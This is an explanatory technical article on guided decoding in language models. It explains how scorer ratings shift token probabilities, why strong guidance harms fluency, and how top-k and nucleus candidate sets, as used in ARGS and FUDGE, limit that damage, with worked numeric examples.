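# Restricting Candidate Tokens and Scheduling Guidance to Keep Guided Text Fluent

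## What does guided decoding do to the next token, and how does fluency fail?

Guided decoding is a family of methods for steering a language model as it generates text, without changing the model. A second, usually smaller model rates the text so far with each possible next word added, based on some property such as a cheerful tone, politeness or harmlessness. The ratings then shift the first model's choice of word. The approach is appealing mostly because retraining a large model is expensive and must be repeated for every new property, while a single rating model can steer many language models. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) treats guided decoding as the generation-time counterpart of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train a model toward what people prefer.

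Guided decoding often makes text less fluent. Any change to a model's output can damage qualities that the ratings do not cover, as Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, and fluency is one of those qualities. Gentle steering usually does little harm, but hard steering can produce loops, broken grammar or nonsense, and the arithmetic of a single step shows why.

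### The guided rule

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of many thousands. At each step, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. A selection rule picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next position. Greedy selection always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 is picked about three times in ten. The text ends when the rule picks a special end-of-text token.

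Most methods work with the logarithms of these probabilities. The logarithm of 1 is 0, and smaller probabilities have more negative logarithms, such as −0.92 for 0.4 and −6.91 for 0.001. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities.

Call the steered model the base model, and write p(v) for the probability it gives to token v. Call the rating model the scorer, and write r(v) for its rating of the text so far with v added. Guided decoding multiplies the rating by a guidance weight w and adds it to the log-probability:

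score(v) = log p(v) + w·r(v)

Exponentiating these scores and dividing by their total turns them back into probabilities. The result is the guided distribution q:

q(v) ∝ p(v)·exp(w·r(v))

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the common form of token-by-token reward guidance. Greedy choice or sampling then uses q instead of p. When w = 0, q and p are identical. Only differences between ratings matter, because a constant added to all of them cancels in the division.

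The scorer may be a reward model, which rates text on an open scale, as in *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024). It may also be a classifier that estimates the probability that the finished text will have some attribute. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) multiplies the base probability by the classifier's probability, which is the same rule with r equal to the logarithm of the classifier's output and w = 1.

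The effect of a guidance weight depends on the scale of the scores it multiplies, so a larger weight doesn't necessarily mean stronger steering. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) used weights from 10 to 300 to steer away from toxic text, with rewards between 0 and 1. Khanov and colleagues settled on a weight of 1.5 for one of their models, with a reward model whose average ratings reached 6 or 7.

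Einbinder and colleagues set out a justification for the exponential. Among all ways of redistributing probability at one step, it achieves the highest average rating after subtracting a penalty for departing from the base model. The penalty is 1/w times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Raising w reduces the penalty for departures, including those toward tokens to which the base model gives very low probability.

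### Six tokens after "The film was"

Suppose the text so far is "The film was", the aim is a positive review, and the vocabulary has only six tokens. The scorer rates them sensibly, except that it mistakenly gives "!!!" a 4, twice the rating of "superb". Each cell on the right of the table shows p·exp(w·r), followed by the token's share of the column total.

| Token | p | r | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
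|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.400 | 1 | 1.087 (62.8%) | 2.956 (42.2%) | 8.034 (4.6%) |
| long | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 (17.3%) | 0.300 (4.3%) | 0.300 (0.2%) |
| bad | 0.200 | −1 | 0.074 (4.3%) | 0.027 (0.4%) | 0.010 (0.0%) |
| fine | 0.090 | 0.5 | 0.148 (8.6%) | 0.245 (3.5%) | 0.403 (0.2%) |
| superb | 0.009 | 2 | 0.067 (3.8%) | 0.491 (7.0%) | 3.631 (2.1%) |
| !!! | 0.001 | 4 | 0.055 (3.2%) | 2.981 (42.6%) | 162.755 (92.9%) |
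| Total | 1.000 | | 1.730 | 7.000 | 175.133 |

At w = 1, the product for "!!!" is 0.001 × e⁴ = 0.001 × 54.6 = 0.055, so its share is 0.055 / 1.730, or about 3%. At w = 2, the multiplier is e⁸, or 2,981, and the share is 43%. At w = 3, the multiplier is e¹², or 162,755, and the share is 93%.

At w = 1 the guidance mostly works. "Good" rises from 40% to 63%, "bad" falls from 20% to 4%, and "superb" becomes four times as likely. But without guidance "good" is 400 times as likely as "!!!", and because their ratings differ by 3, each unit of w divides that ratio by e³, about 20. "Good" is therefore about 20 times as likely as "!!!" at w = 1, the two are about equally likely at w = 2, and "!!!" is about 20 times as likely as "good" at w = 3.

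As w increases, sampled text gets gradually worse. Greedy decoding shows no problem until w reaches 1.997, when "!!!" becomes more likely than "good" and is chosen every time.

"Superb" best serves the aim, but its share rises to 7% at w = 2 and then drops to 2% as the share of "!!!" grows. Too much guidance can therefore work against the aim. Khanov and colleagues found a similar pattern in whole answers: average reward rose with the weight up to a point and then declined, even though the same reward model guided and scored the answers. They suspect that a high weight favours short-term reward over the coherence of the whole answer.

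### Why the scorer makes such mistakes

A reward model could plausibly give "!!!" a rating of 4. Reward models usually learn from pairs of finished answers in which a person has marked the better one, but guided decoding uses them to rate unfinished text. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that training on finished answers alone leaves the ratings of partial texts undetermined, so a model can fit the training data perfectly and still give a partial text any rating.

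The theorem shows what can happen but not how often. Their experiments suggest that the problem matters in practice. When they also trained the reward model on partial texts and still chose tokens greedily, the average reward of summaries of Reddit posts, as judged by a separate reward model, rose from 1.57 with ARGS to 2.06. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) notes that ratings can also be too low when taken in the middle of a word, even if the text is going well.

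The exponential then magnifies any errors in the ratings, so a scorer that is accurate enough for gentle guidance may be far too inaccurate for strong guidance. If no rating is off by more than η, the errors can misplace at most tanh(wη/2) of the probability at a step, and Einbinder and colleagues show that the worst case reaches this bound. With ratings accurate to within 0.5, the bound is 24% at w = 1, 46% at w = 2 and 64% at w = 3.

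### The forms of failure

*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) gives a vivid early example of what happens as the weight grows. It steered a small chat model with the same kind of sum, but used hand-written word features, such as rarity, in place of a learned scorer. Replying to a person who was studying law, the model without guidance answered "That sounds like a lot of fun!" With a weight of 3 on rarity, it added a sensible follow-up question. At 7 the reply was ungrammatical: "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test". At 10 it was "Oh wow!" followed by a string of rare tokens that formed no sentence. At −5 the whole reply was "Oh".

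The guidance weight at which replies turned to nonsense differed from one example to the next, so no single weight could guide all of them strongly and keep them all fluent.

Repetition is another common failure. When See and colleagues rewarded question words and question marks, one result was "What???????". A fixed weight boosts the same token at every step, even when the text already has enough of it. Learned scorers produce subtler loops. In one sample from Khanov and colleagues, a parent asks how to teach a child addition, and five sentences in a row begin "I think the best way". Guidance does not always make repetition worse, though. Over Khanov and colleagues' whole test set, the guided answers repeated fewer word sequences than the base model's greedy answers, with a diversity score of 0.67 against 0.62 (higher means less repetition).

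Guided text can also stay grammatical but drift off the prompt. Deng and Raffel print a sample in which GeDi, an earlier guided method, was asked to continue "Meanwhile the iron and lead" in a positive tone and wrote about dancing friends, jests and songs. Steering toward the topic can fail as well. When See and colleagues strongly rewarded closeness to the other speaker's last message, their model answered a question about coffee with little more than a list of drinks.

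The end-of-text marker is a token like any other, so an error in its rating can cut an answer short. Text can also end early without a scorer. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) ran the language model GPT-2 with beam search, which keeps several partial texts and looks for the most probable complete text. When the search kept 64 or more partial texts, the output tended to end straight after the prompt.

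### Why one bad token harms the tokens after it

A stray "!!!" can also damage the text that follows, because the base model predicts each token from the ones before it. Base models learn from human writing, in which few sentences begin "The film was !!!", so their probabilities after such an opening are a poorer guide to what a person would write. Holtzman and colleagues describe a model that samples too many unlikely tokens as "confusing itself", meaning that it builds a context that makes it hard to return to ordinary prose. In guided decoding, the scorer rates continuations of the same damaged text, so its next ratings may also be less reliable.

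Loops reinforce themselves in a similar way. In the same study, a phrase became more probable with each repetition. This held for the vast majority of phrases the team tried, including random ones.

A guidance weight that looks harmless at a single step can still spoil most answers of ordinary length, because small risks add up over a text. Suppose every step had a 3.2% chance of producing a bad token, which is the probability of "!!!" at w = 1. Sampling would then produce at least one bad token within 20 tokens 47% of the time, and within 100 tokens 96% of the time. At the base model's 0.1%, the figure for 100 tokens would be just under 10%.

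### Perplexity and coherence

The usual proxy for fluency is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. It is the exponential of the negative average log-probability that the model assigns to each token in the text. A perplexity of 12 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

Perplexity often rises with guidance. In Deng and Raffel's experiments on toxic text, increasing the guidance weight from 10 to 300 raised perplexity from 12.5 to 20.0 and lowered the toxicity score from 0.265 to 0.099. Perplexity rose even though the decoder chose only among the base model's 20 most likely tokens.

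Holtzman and colleagues conclude that good text should have a perplexity close to that of human text, which they measured at 12.4, rather than as low as possible. Text that GPT-2 generated by greedy choice had a perplexity of 1.5, and 74% of the passages ended in a repetition loop. Text sampled from the full distribution had a perplexity of 22.7 and tended toward incoherence. Perplexity also depends on what the judging model was trained on. In a test on rhymed couplets, Yang and Klein found a perplexity of 71 for their guided lines and 334 for Shakespeare's.

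Perplexity also need not rise steadily with the guidance weight. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which fill in a masked text over many passes instead of writing from left to right. On all seven of its tasks, perplexity was lowest at a weight of 0.5. On the sentiment task, it fell from 84 without guidance to 31 at that weight. At a weight of 4, perplexity was 3.6 to 11.2 times its minimum, depending on the task. We can't tell from perplexity alone whether the drop to 31 reflects better writing or only more predictable writing.

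Coherence is how well a text hangs together and fits its prompt, and papers measure it in different ways. Khanov and colleagues use a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compute how closely the lists for the prompt and the continuation align. By this measure, their guided text stayed coherent at weights of 0.5 and 1 but became less coherent when the weight was too large. The measure mainly detects drift from the prompt, so an answer that stays on topic can still score well despite repetition or bad grammar.

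### The safeguards in outline

Four main methods keep strong guidance from wrecking the text. One is to limit how much guidance can change any token's score at one step. In the example, a cap would reduce the 4 that "!!!" received.

Another way to keep guided text fluent is to schedule the guidance weight, so that it changes along the text or from step to step. *ECO Decoding* (Shin, Kim and Ko, 2025) argues for this because a fixed weight keeps steering the choice of token even where the text needs one particular word to stay fluent.

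Guided decoding can also skip guidance at steps where the base model gives its top token a high probability. *To Intervene or Not* (2026) describes a version that keeps the base model's top token if its probability reaches a threshold and otherwise takes the token from a second language model.

The most common safeguard limits each step to a set of candidate tokens and gives all others probability zero, however highly the scorer rates them. Two ways of choosing the set come from unguided sampling. Top-k keeps the k tokens with the highest probability under the base model. In the film example, k = 3 keeps "good", "long" and "bad". Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.95 it also keeps "fine", because the first three tokens add up to only 0.90. Top-k keeps the same number of tokens at every step, while a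 nucleus grows when the base model spreads its probability widely and shrinks when a few tokens hold most of it.

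## Why does removing unlikely tokens limit the damage?

The film example had one absurd token with an inflated rating, but at a real step tens of thousands of tokens make no sense. The base model gives each of them a tiny probability, but a scorer that rates so many tokens will badly overrate some. *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), which rates tokens by comparing a strong language model with a weak one, gives "NetMessage" as an example of an implausible token that can score highly. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) warns more generally that a decoder that only maximises reward can concentrate on unnatural text the base model would rarely write. A candidate set excludes these unlikely tokens, so the scorer's errors on them can't affect the output.

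### How errors lift the tail

The few likely tokens form the head, and all the others form the tail. Suppose the tail has 50,000 tokens that share 2% of the base probability, or 0.0000004 each. Suppose also that every token should get the same rating, but the scorer adds an independent random error to each rating, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

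Guidance multiplies each token's probability by exp(w × error). When wσ = 1, an error of +2σ multiplies the probability by 7.4 and an error of −2σ divides it by 7.4. The average of these two factors is 3.8 rather than 1, so the errors don't cancel. For normally distributed errors, the average factor is exp(w²σ²/2).

Because the tail has so many tokens, its total weight grows by roughly this average. The head has only a few tokens, and most errors are small, so we can take its factor to be about 1. At wσ = 2, the tail's expected weight is 0.02 × e² = 0.148 and the head's is 0.98, so the tail's share is 0.148 / 1.128, or 13%.

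| wσ | Average factor | Tail's share | Tail's share if half the error variance is common to all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 13.1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 90.0 | 64.8% | 16.2% |

At wσ = 3, nearly two-thirds of sampled tokens would come from the tail, even though the scorer has no bias toward those tokens. A small number of them cause most of the harm. Half of the tail's weight falls on tokens with errors above wσ standard deviations, about 1,140 of the 50,000 tokens at wσ = 2 and only about 67 at wσ = 3.

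Greedy decoding fails at a slightly higher wσ, because a single tail token has to overtake the top token. If the top token has a probability of 0.4, it starts out a million times as likely as any one tail token. The largest of 50,000 normal errors is typically about 4.2σ, so a tail token first overtakes the top token at a wσ of about 3.3. In a real tail, some tokens are much more likely than others, and those could overtake it at a lower wσ.

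The tail gains because it has many tokens and the head has few. If thousands of tokens were reasonable, as they may be at the start of a sentence, the head would get nearly the same average boost as the tail, and the tail's share would stay close to 2%. The danger is therefore greatest when the base model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. This is one reason to use a relative threshold, which keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's.

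### Real errors are correlated

Real scorers' errors are not independent or normally distributed. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten reward models rate every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model gave ratings of 4.34 and 4.31 to two versions of "love" that differ only in a leading space. A scorer that is wrong about one of these tokens is probably wrong about the other.

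Correlation between token errors can reduce the damage or increase it. An error common to the whole vocabulary cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, which is why the last column of the table is lower. An error common only to the tail raises or lowers all the tail tokens together. If every tail token had the same error at wσ = 2, the tail's share of the probability would usually be small, but it would exceed half at about one step in 39.

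The errors may not follow a bell curve either. In all ten models, a few tokens scored far above the average, and if the errors are skewed the same way, large overratings are more common than the table assumes. However, eight of the ten models rated more common words higher for this prompt, which might keep the ratings of unlikely tokens down. The standard deviation of the ratings also varied widely between models, from less than 0.04 to about 3.5. The standard deviation includes real differences between tokens, so it is not an estimate of σ, but its variation shows why a weight that suits one reward model may be far too strong for another.

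In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined what happens when extreme errors are even more common. If the errors have a heavy tail, the average of exp(w × error) is infinite for any positive w, so no weight is safe in theory. In their tests of two reward models, the ratings mostly looked close to normal, although one test was ambiguous. They also think the errors are probably not independent. The table therefore illustrates how a tail can grow, but its percentages don't predict what any particular scorer will do.

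### The film example with four candidates

Now suppose the decoder in the film example keeps only the four most likely tokens. The products p·exp(w·r) don't change, but the total no longer includes "superb" or "!!!". At w = 2 the total falls from 7.000 to 3.527, so the share of "good" is 2.956 / 3.527, or 84%.

| Token | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 67.6% | 83.8% | 91.8% |
| long | 18.6% | 8.5% | 3.4% |
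| bad | 4.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| fine | 9.2% | 6.9% | 4.6% |
| superb | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| !!! | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More guidance now makes a positive word more likely at every weight shown, and "!!!" can never appear. But "superb", the word that best serves the aim, can't appear either. Keeping five tokens would have been ideal here, giving "superb" a probability of 12% at w = 2 and 29% at w = 3. The decoder can't identify this cutoff, because the base model's probabilities don't show that the fifth token is excellent and the sixth is nonsense.

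Unlikely tokens have to be removed before guidance is applied. At w = 2 the four likeliest tokens in the guided distribution are "!!!", "good", "superb" and "long", so keeping only those four would retain "!!!" and drop "fine". *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) guides a base model with the difference between two other language models, one trained on wanted text and one on unwanted text. Before applying this guidance, it sets the score of every token outside the base model's top-k or nucleus set to minus infinity, so no finite amount of guidance can bring a removed token back.

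Guidance can still have a large effect when it is restricted to likely tokens. When Liu and colleagues steered a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's interface gave them only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. Guidance within those 100 reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 52% to 11%. Restriction also saves computation. *SyRuP* (2026), a method for making models follow a developer's standing instructions, reranks only the base model's top-k tokens, partly to avoid computing rewards for the whole vocabulary.

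### A bound on each step

A candidate set also gives a guarantee that needs no assumptions about the scorer's errors. Let s be the total base probability of the tokens in the set, and let R be the difference between their highest and lowest ratings. For a token v in the set,

q(v) = p(v)·exp(w·r(v)) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(u)·exp(w·r(u)) over all tokens u in the set. Every rating in that sum is at least the lowest one, r_min, so Z is at least s·exp(w·r_min). The rating of v is at most the highest one, r_max. Therefore

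q(v)/p(v) ≤ exp(w·r_max) / (s·exp(w·r_min)) = exp(wR)/s

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p is the average of log(q(v)/p(v)) over tokens v drawn from q. An average can't exceed the largest value being averaged, so the divergence at that step is at most wR + log(1/s).

In the film example at w = 2, the full vocabulary has s = 1 and R = 5, so guidance could multiply a token's probability by up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With four candidates, s = 0.99 and R = 2, so the limit is 55. The actual increases are much smaller. Guidance makes "!!!" 426 times as likely without the cut, while the largest increase with the cut is a factor of 2.1, for "good". The cut also reduces the divergence from 2.61 to 0.47.

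The bound improves this much only because the cut happens to remove the highest rating. If the scorer had mistakenly given "bad" the rating of 4, "bad" would have stayed in the set and taken 99% of the probability at w = 2. A candidate set limits which tokens guidance can promote, but not how strongly. Capping limits the strength directly, by limiting R.

The log(1/s) term is the decoder's divergence from the base model when it uses a candidate set without guidance. This term is tiny for the four-token set, but keeping only "good" would raise it to log(1/0.4) = 0.92, about twice the divergence of the four-token set with guidance at w = 2. So a smaller set doesn't always keep the decoder closer to the base model.

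### Why safe steps can still make a bad text

The bound applies to one step, and the divergences add up over the text. If every step had a divergence of 0.47, a text of 100 tokens would have a total of 47. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, point out that a factor of at most 2 at each step can still become a factor of 2ᴴ for a text of H tokens, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 tokens.

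They also give an example in which a candidate set would not help. The vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and c, which are equally likely at every step, and the aim is to avoid c. The scorer correctly rules out c but slightly overrates a. If it overrates a by 10%, guided sampling picks a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This misplaces only about 2% of the probability at one step, but about 19% over texts of 100 tokens and 55% over texts of 1,000. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this kind of error grows with the square root of the text's length until the guided distribution is badly wrong. Since a and b are equally likely under the base model, no probability cutoff can separate them.

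A text can also go wrong when every token in it is plausible. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team studied a model that reinforcement learning had made better at mathematics. Where the model's predictions differed strongly from those of its base version, the team used the base version's token instead. Replacing about 29 tokens per answer, or 5% of the text, cut accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 25.5% to about 8%, the base version's level. Most of the replacements were reasonable in context. The experiment measured accuracy rather than fluency, but it shows how much a few plausible tokens can change what follows.

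### A proof that a threshold can work

Decoders also cut off unlikely tokens when there is no guidance, and *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why this helps. The paper compares the model's probability for each token with the true probability, which is how often that token would come next in the kind of text the model learned from. Some tokens have a true probability of zero, and a good cutoff should remove all of them.

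They assume that the model never underestimates any token too badly: for some δ, p(v) ≥ p*(v)·exp(−δ) for every token v, where p(v) is the model's probability and p*(v) is the true one. From this they prove that the model can't overestimate any token's probability by more than 1 − exp(−δ). Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so any excess on one token must come from shortfalls on others. Each of the others can fall short by at most a fraction 1 − exp(−δ) of its true probability, and those true probabilities add up to at most 1.

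A token with a true probability of zero therefore has a model probability of at most 1 − exp(−δ). Any threshold at or above that value removes every such token. The same reasoning applies to top-k and nucleus sampling, which act as thresholds that change from step to step.

The proof is sound, but its assumption is very demanding at the thresholds people use. Finlayson and colleagues chose fixed thresholds of 0.0003 or 0.0009 for different sizes of GPT-2, because these made the output most similar to human text. The theorem covers a threshold of 0.0009 only if no true probability is more than 0.09% higher than the model's estimate. If the model's estimate is 0.4, for example, the true probability can be at most 0.40036. If true probabilities could be up to 10% higher than the estimates, the threshold would have to be 0.091, which would remove even "fine" from the film example.

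The only proven value of δ comes from the smallest probability the model gives to any token. In the film example, that probability is 0.001, and the resulting threshold of 0.999 would remove every token. The theorem explains how a threshold could work but doesn't prove that the thresholds used in practice do.

A threshold also can't correct the model's ranking. After the word "Taylor", GPT-2 gives "Sw", a fragment of "Swift", a slightly higher probability than "Hanson". One of the rules they tested kept "Sw" and dropped "Hanson", and no threshold could keep "Hanson" while dropping "Sw". They trace some of these mistakes to the model's final layer, which has too few dimensions to set the probabilities of all tokens independently. Their alternative uses the structure of that layer to keep some less likely tokens while rejecting more likely ones. In one comparison, human judges preferred its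 text 43% of the time and the threshold method's 38%, and the rest were ties.

If the cut comes before guidance, the scorer can't change which tokens survive, but it can change how often each one appears, which the theorem doesn't cover. A threshold of 0.0009 would keep "!!!" in the film example, because its probability is 0.001. Without guidance, "!!!" would appear only about once in a thousand times, which hardly matters, but with guidance at w = 3 it would appear 93% of the time. A person might occasionally write "The film was !!!", so "!!!" may well pass the theorem's test, but a decoder that writes it almost every time has failed. A threshold that works well for ordinary sampling may therefore be too loose for guided decoding. Guidance can also lead the text into unusual contexts, where the model may underestimate token probabilities more severely and δ may be larger.

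Two other theories of truncation also account for errors in the language model but not for errors in a separate scorer. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) treats a language model as a blend of the true distribution and a smoothing term that spreads a little probability over the whole vocabulary, which truncation tries to undo. *Decoding Game* (Klusowski, 2024) models text generation as a game against an opponent who distorts the true probabilities, and shows that cutting the tail and rescaling the rest approximates the best strategy.

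### When the wanted token is outside the set

Real candidate sets can also exclude good tokens, as the set in the film example excluded "superb". The nucleus set that Finlayson and colleagues computed for GPT-2 after "Donald" contained only "Trump", so guidance could not produce "Glover", as in the actor Donald Glover, at any weight.

The cut can also trap a text in a loop. After ten repetitions of "The feeling!", GPT-2 gave " The" a probability of 95%, and again the nucleus contained only that token. The next most likely token, a line break at 2.3%, might have ended the loop, but even a scorer that strongly penalised repetition could not have chosen it because the cut had removed it.

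Studies of retrained models give a rough idea of how often wanted tokens fall outside a small set. They take text from a model after further training and check how its original version ranked each token. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), 92.2% of the tokens written by a Llama 2 chat model were among the original model's top three, and the other 7.8% ranked lower. The tokens whose rank changed most were mainly stylistic, such as discourse markers.

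How often a trained model chooses a token outside the original model's top few depends heavily on the kind of training. *The Imitation Game* (2026) found that 5.5% of a model's choices fell outside the original top three after training on example answers, but only 0.2% did after reinforcement learning. *Sparse but Critical* found that even at the steps where reinforcement learning had changed the probabilities most, more than 80% of the trained models' first choices were among the original top three. Larger candidate sets would exclude fewer of these choices. But a scorer may rate different tokens highly from those that training favours, so these percentages are only a guide.

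Some useful changes do promote tokens that were originally very unlikely. *Rebellious Student* (2026) trains models by reinforcing correct solutions that differ from what a better-informed copy of the model would write. Among the trained model's new first choices, tokens with an original probability below 0.001 were more than ten times as common as with two other training methods. At the steps that changed most, only about half of its top 20 tokens were in the original top 20. One model trained this way averaged 27.9% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 19.8% after standard reinforcement learning. The experiment doesn't establish that the rare tokens caused the gain, but restricting candidates to the original top 20 would have excluded many of the tokens that the better model preferred.

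A less drastic rule keeps the tail tokens but gives them no guidance. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) tried this when steering a small chat model with the ratio between a large model's probabilities and a small model's. Because such ratios can become enormous for very unlikely tokens, tokens outside the chat model's nucleus kept their ordinary weight. In the film example at w = 2, this rule would leave "!!!" at 0.03% and "superb" at 0.25%. Both would remain possible, but the high rating of "superb" would not raise its probability.

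The rule made little difference in their test. Without it, answers averaged 0.300 factual errors per prompt, as judged by GPT-4. The average was 0.289 with a nucleus of 0.95, but rose to 0.352 and 0.348 with tighter nuclei of 0.9 and 0.8. Helpfulness stayed between 66.8 and 67.2 throughout. The base weights had already worked fairly well without protection, so the test provides little evidence of how the rule would perform with a scorer that makes larger errors.

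## How many candidates do ARGS and FUDGE keep, and does the number matter?

FUDGE keeps 200 candidate tokens at each step, and ARGS keeps 10 in most of its experiments. Both methods make this cut before applying guidance. Neither team chose its number mainly to protect fluency, and neither found a clear effect on fluency when it tried other numbers. Later work gives better evidence that the number matters, mostly when guidance is strong.

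### One step of FUDGE

FUDGE applies Bayes' rule to the choice of token. Suppose the finished text should have some attribute, such as formality. Let c(v) be the probability that the text will turn out formal if the next token is v. Among texts that do turn out formal, the probability that v comes next is then

q(v) ∝ p(v)·c(v)

In logarithms, the score is log p(v) + log c(v). A classifier estimates c(v).

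Yang and Klein train this classifier on every opening of each labelled text, and give each opening the label of the whole text. The classifier therefore learns to predict how an unfinished text will turn out, and can favour tokens whose benefit only appears later. One sample on the topic of space mentions "a mysterious ship that would land on Earth". "Ship" was not on the list of space words that guided the text, but it led naturally to "Earth", which was.

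At each step, FUDGE applies Bayes' rule only to the base model's 200 most likely tokens. In the poetry and topic tests, it then keeps only the ten tokens with the highest guided probability and samples from those.

In the film example, suppose the first cut keeps four tokens and the second keeps two. The classifier estimates that the review will turn out positive with probability 0.8 after "good", 0.4 after "long", 0.1 after "bad" and 0.6 after "fine". Multiplying these by the language model's probabilities gives 0.320, 0.120, 0.020 and 0.054, which normalize to 62%, 23%, 4% and 11%. The second cut keeps only "good" and "long", whose probabilities rise to 73% and 27%.

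Yang and Klein say they make the first cut to save computation. They call the 200 tokens "a cheap approximation to the full distribution" and list the cut among the reasons FUDGE can't guarantee the attribute.

FUDGE also needs the cut less than other methods do to stay fluent, at least when the attribute is common. Without any cut, guidance multiplies a token's probability by c(v)/C, where C is the base model's own chance of producing a text with the attribute, as the classifier estimates it. Since c(v) is at most 1, the factor is at most 1/C. If half of the base model's texts would be positive without guidance, no token's probability can more than double, and "!!!" could rise from 0.1% to at most 0.2%.

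This protection disappears when the attribute is rare. In the poetry test, the second line of a couplet had to fit the metre, rhyme with the first line and end a sentence. The unguided model produced no such line in 154 attempts, so C was tiny and the classifiers could have boosted unlikely tokens enormously.

### One step of ARGS

ARGS uses the general guided rule, score(v) = log p(v) + w·r(v), with a reward model's rating as r(v). It computes this score only for the base model's k most likely tokens. The greedy version picks the token with the highest score, and the sampling version picks token v with probability

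exp(score(v)/τ) / Σ exp(score(u)/τ)

where the sum runs over the k candidates. The temperature τ controls how random the choice is, and as it approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy selection.

Khanov and colleagues mostly use the greedy version. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 raised the diversity score from 0.67 to 0.77 but lowered the average reward from 6.87 to 6.56. The similarity between prompt and answer was almost the same (0.525 and 0.526).

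ARGS describes the cut as "reducing the search space to probable tokens", which suggests a concern for fluency. But it chose k = 10 because, together with its choice of weight, that value gave the highest average reward on a validation set, so any protection of fluency was partly a by-product. The cut matters more in ARGS than in FUDGE because a reward has no fixed maximum, so no bound like FUDGE's 1/C limits how far guidance can raise a token's score.

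### What each candidate costs

If the scorer has to read each candidate separately, every step needs one run of the base model and k runs of the scorer. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) names this as the reason why token-by-token guidance is slow. Khanov and colleagues write the cost of a step as

T(t) = T_LM(t) + k·T_r(t + 1)

where T_LM is the cost of running the base model on t tokens and T_r the cost of running the reward model on those tokens plus one candidate.

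The candidates differ only in their last token, so rereading the whole text for each one would be wasteful. A reward model that reads from left to right can store its computations for the shared text and process only the new token. Deng and Raffel calculate that, for a text of m tokens with k candidates at each step, this reduces the number of tokens the reward model processes from the order of km² to the order of km. However, the stored computations take up memory, and copying them for each candidate slows generation.

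The amount of extra computation depends on how large the scorer is compared with the base model. Deng and Raffel estimate that scoring 20 candidates with the smallest GPT-2 model multiplies the computation per token by 3.4 when the base model is GPT-2 Large, but adds only 3% when it is the much larger LLaMA 65B. By the same arithmetic, scoring 50 candidates would multiply GPT-2 Large's computation by about 7, and scoring GPT-2's whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would multiply it by about 6,000. Scoring 200 candidates is practical for FUDGE because its classifiers are small recurrent networks. Each of its test sets took at most 15 minutes on one graphics card.

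Measured slowdowns for ARGS vary widely. Khanov and colleagues found that, with ten candidates and a 2.7-billion-parameter base model, ARGS took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding and achieved a 6.8% higher reward. In *SyRuP*'s tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ARGS with ten candidates took 5.1 times as long as the unguided model and raised peak memory from 2.9 to 10.2 gigabytes.

Some newer scorers rate every candidate in a single run. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) describes a reward model that processes the text once and outputs ratings for the candidates in its final layer, much as a language model outputs probabilities, so the number of tokens it processes doesn't depend on k. *SyRuP*'s scorer works in a similar way and on its own slows generation by only 4%. With scorers like these, computation time is no longer much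 of a reason to keep the candidate set small.

### Three sizes in FUDGE and two in ARGS

Yang and Klein tested FUDGE with 100, 200 and 400 candidates on seven topics, such as space and politics. Each topic had a list of words that guided the text and a second list of related words that did not. Topic success is the average number of different words from the second list that appear in a text. Grammar is the average probability, according to a separate classifier, that a text is grammatical. They measured perplexity with GPT, an older language model.

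| Candidates | Topic success | Grammar | Perplexity | Spread of perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 48.9 | ±37.9 |
| 200 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 40.7 | ±26.3 |
| 400 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 49.4 | ±56.9 |

Topic success rises slightly with the number of candidates, as it should if a larger set contains more of the wanted tokens. Perplexity shows no such trend. It was lowest with 200 candidates and almost the same for 100 as for 400. If narrower sets made text more predictable, it should have been lowest with 100.

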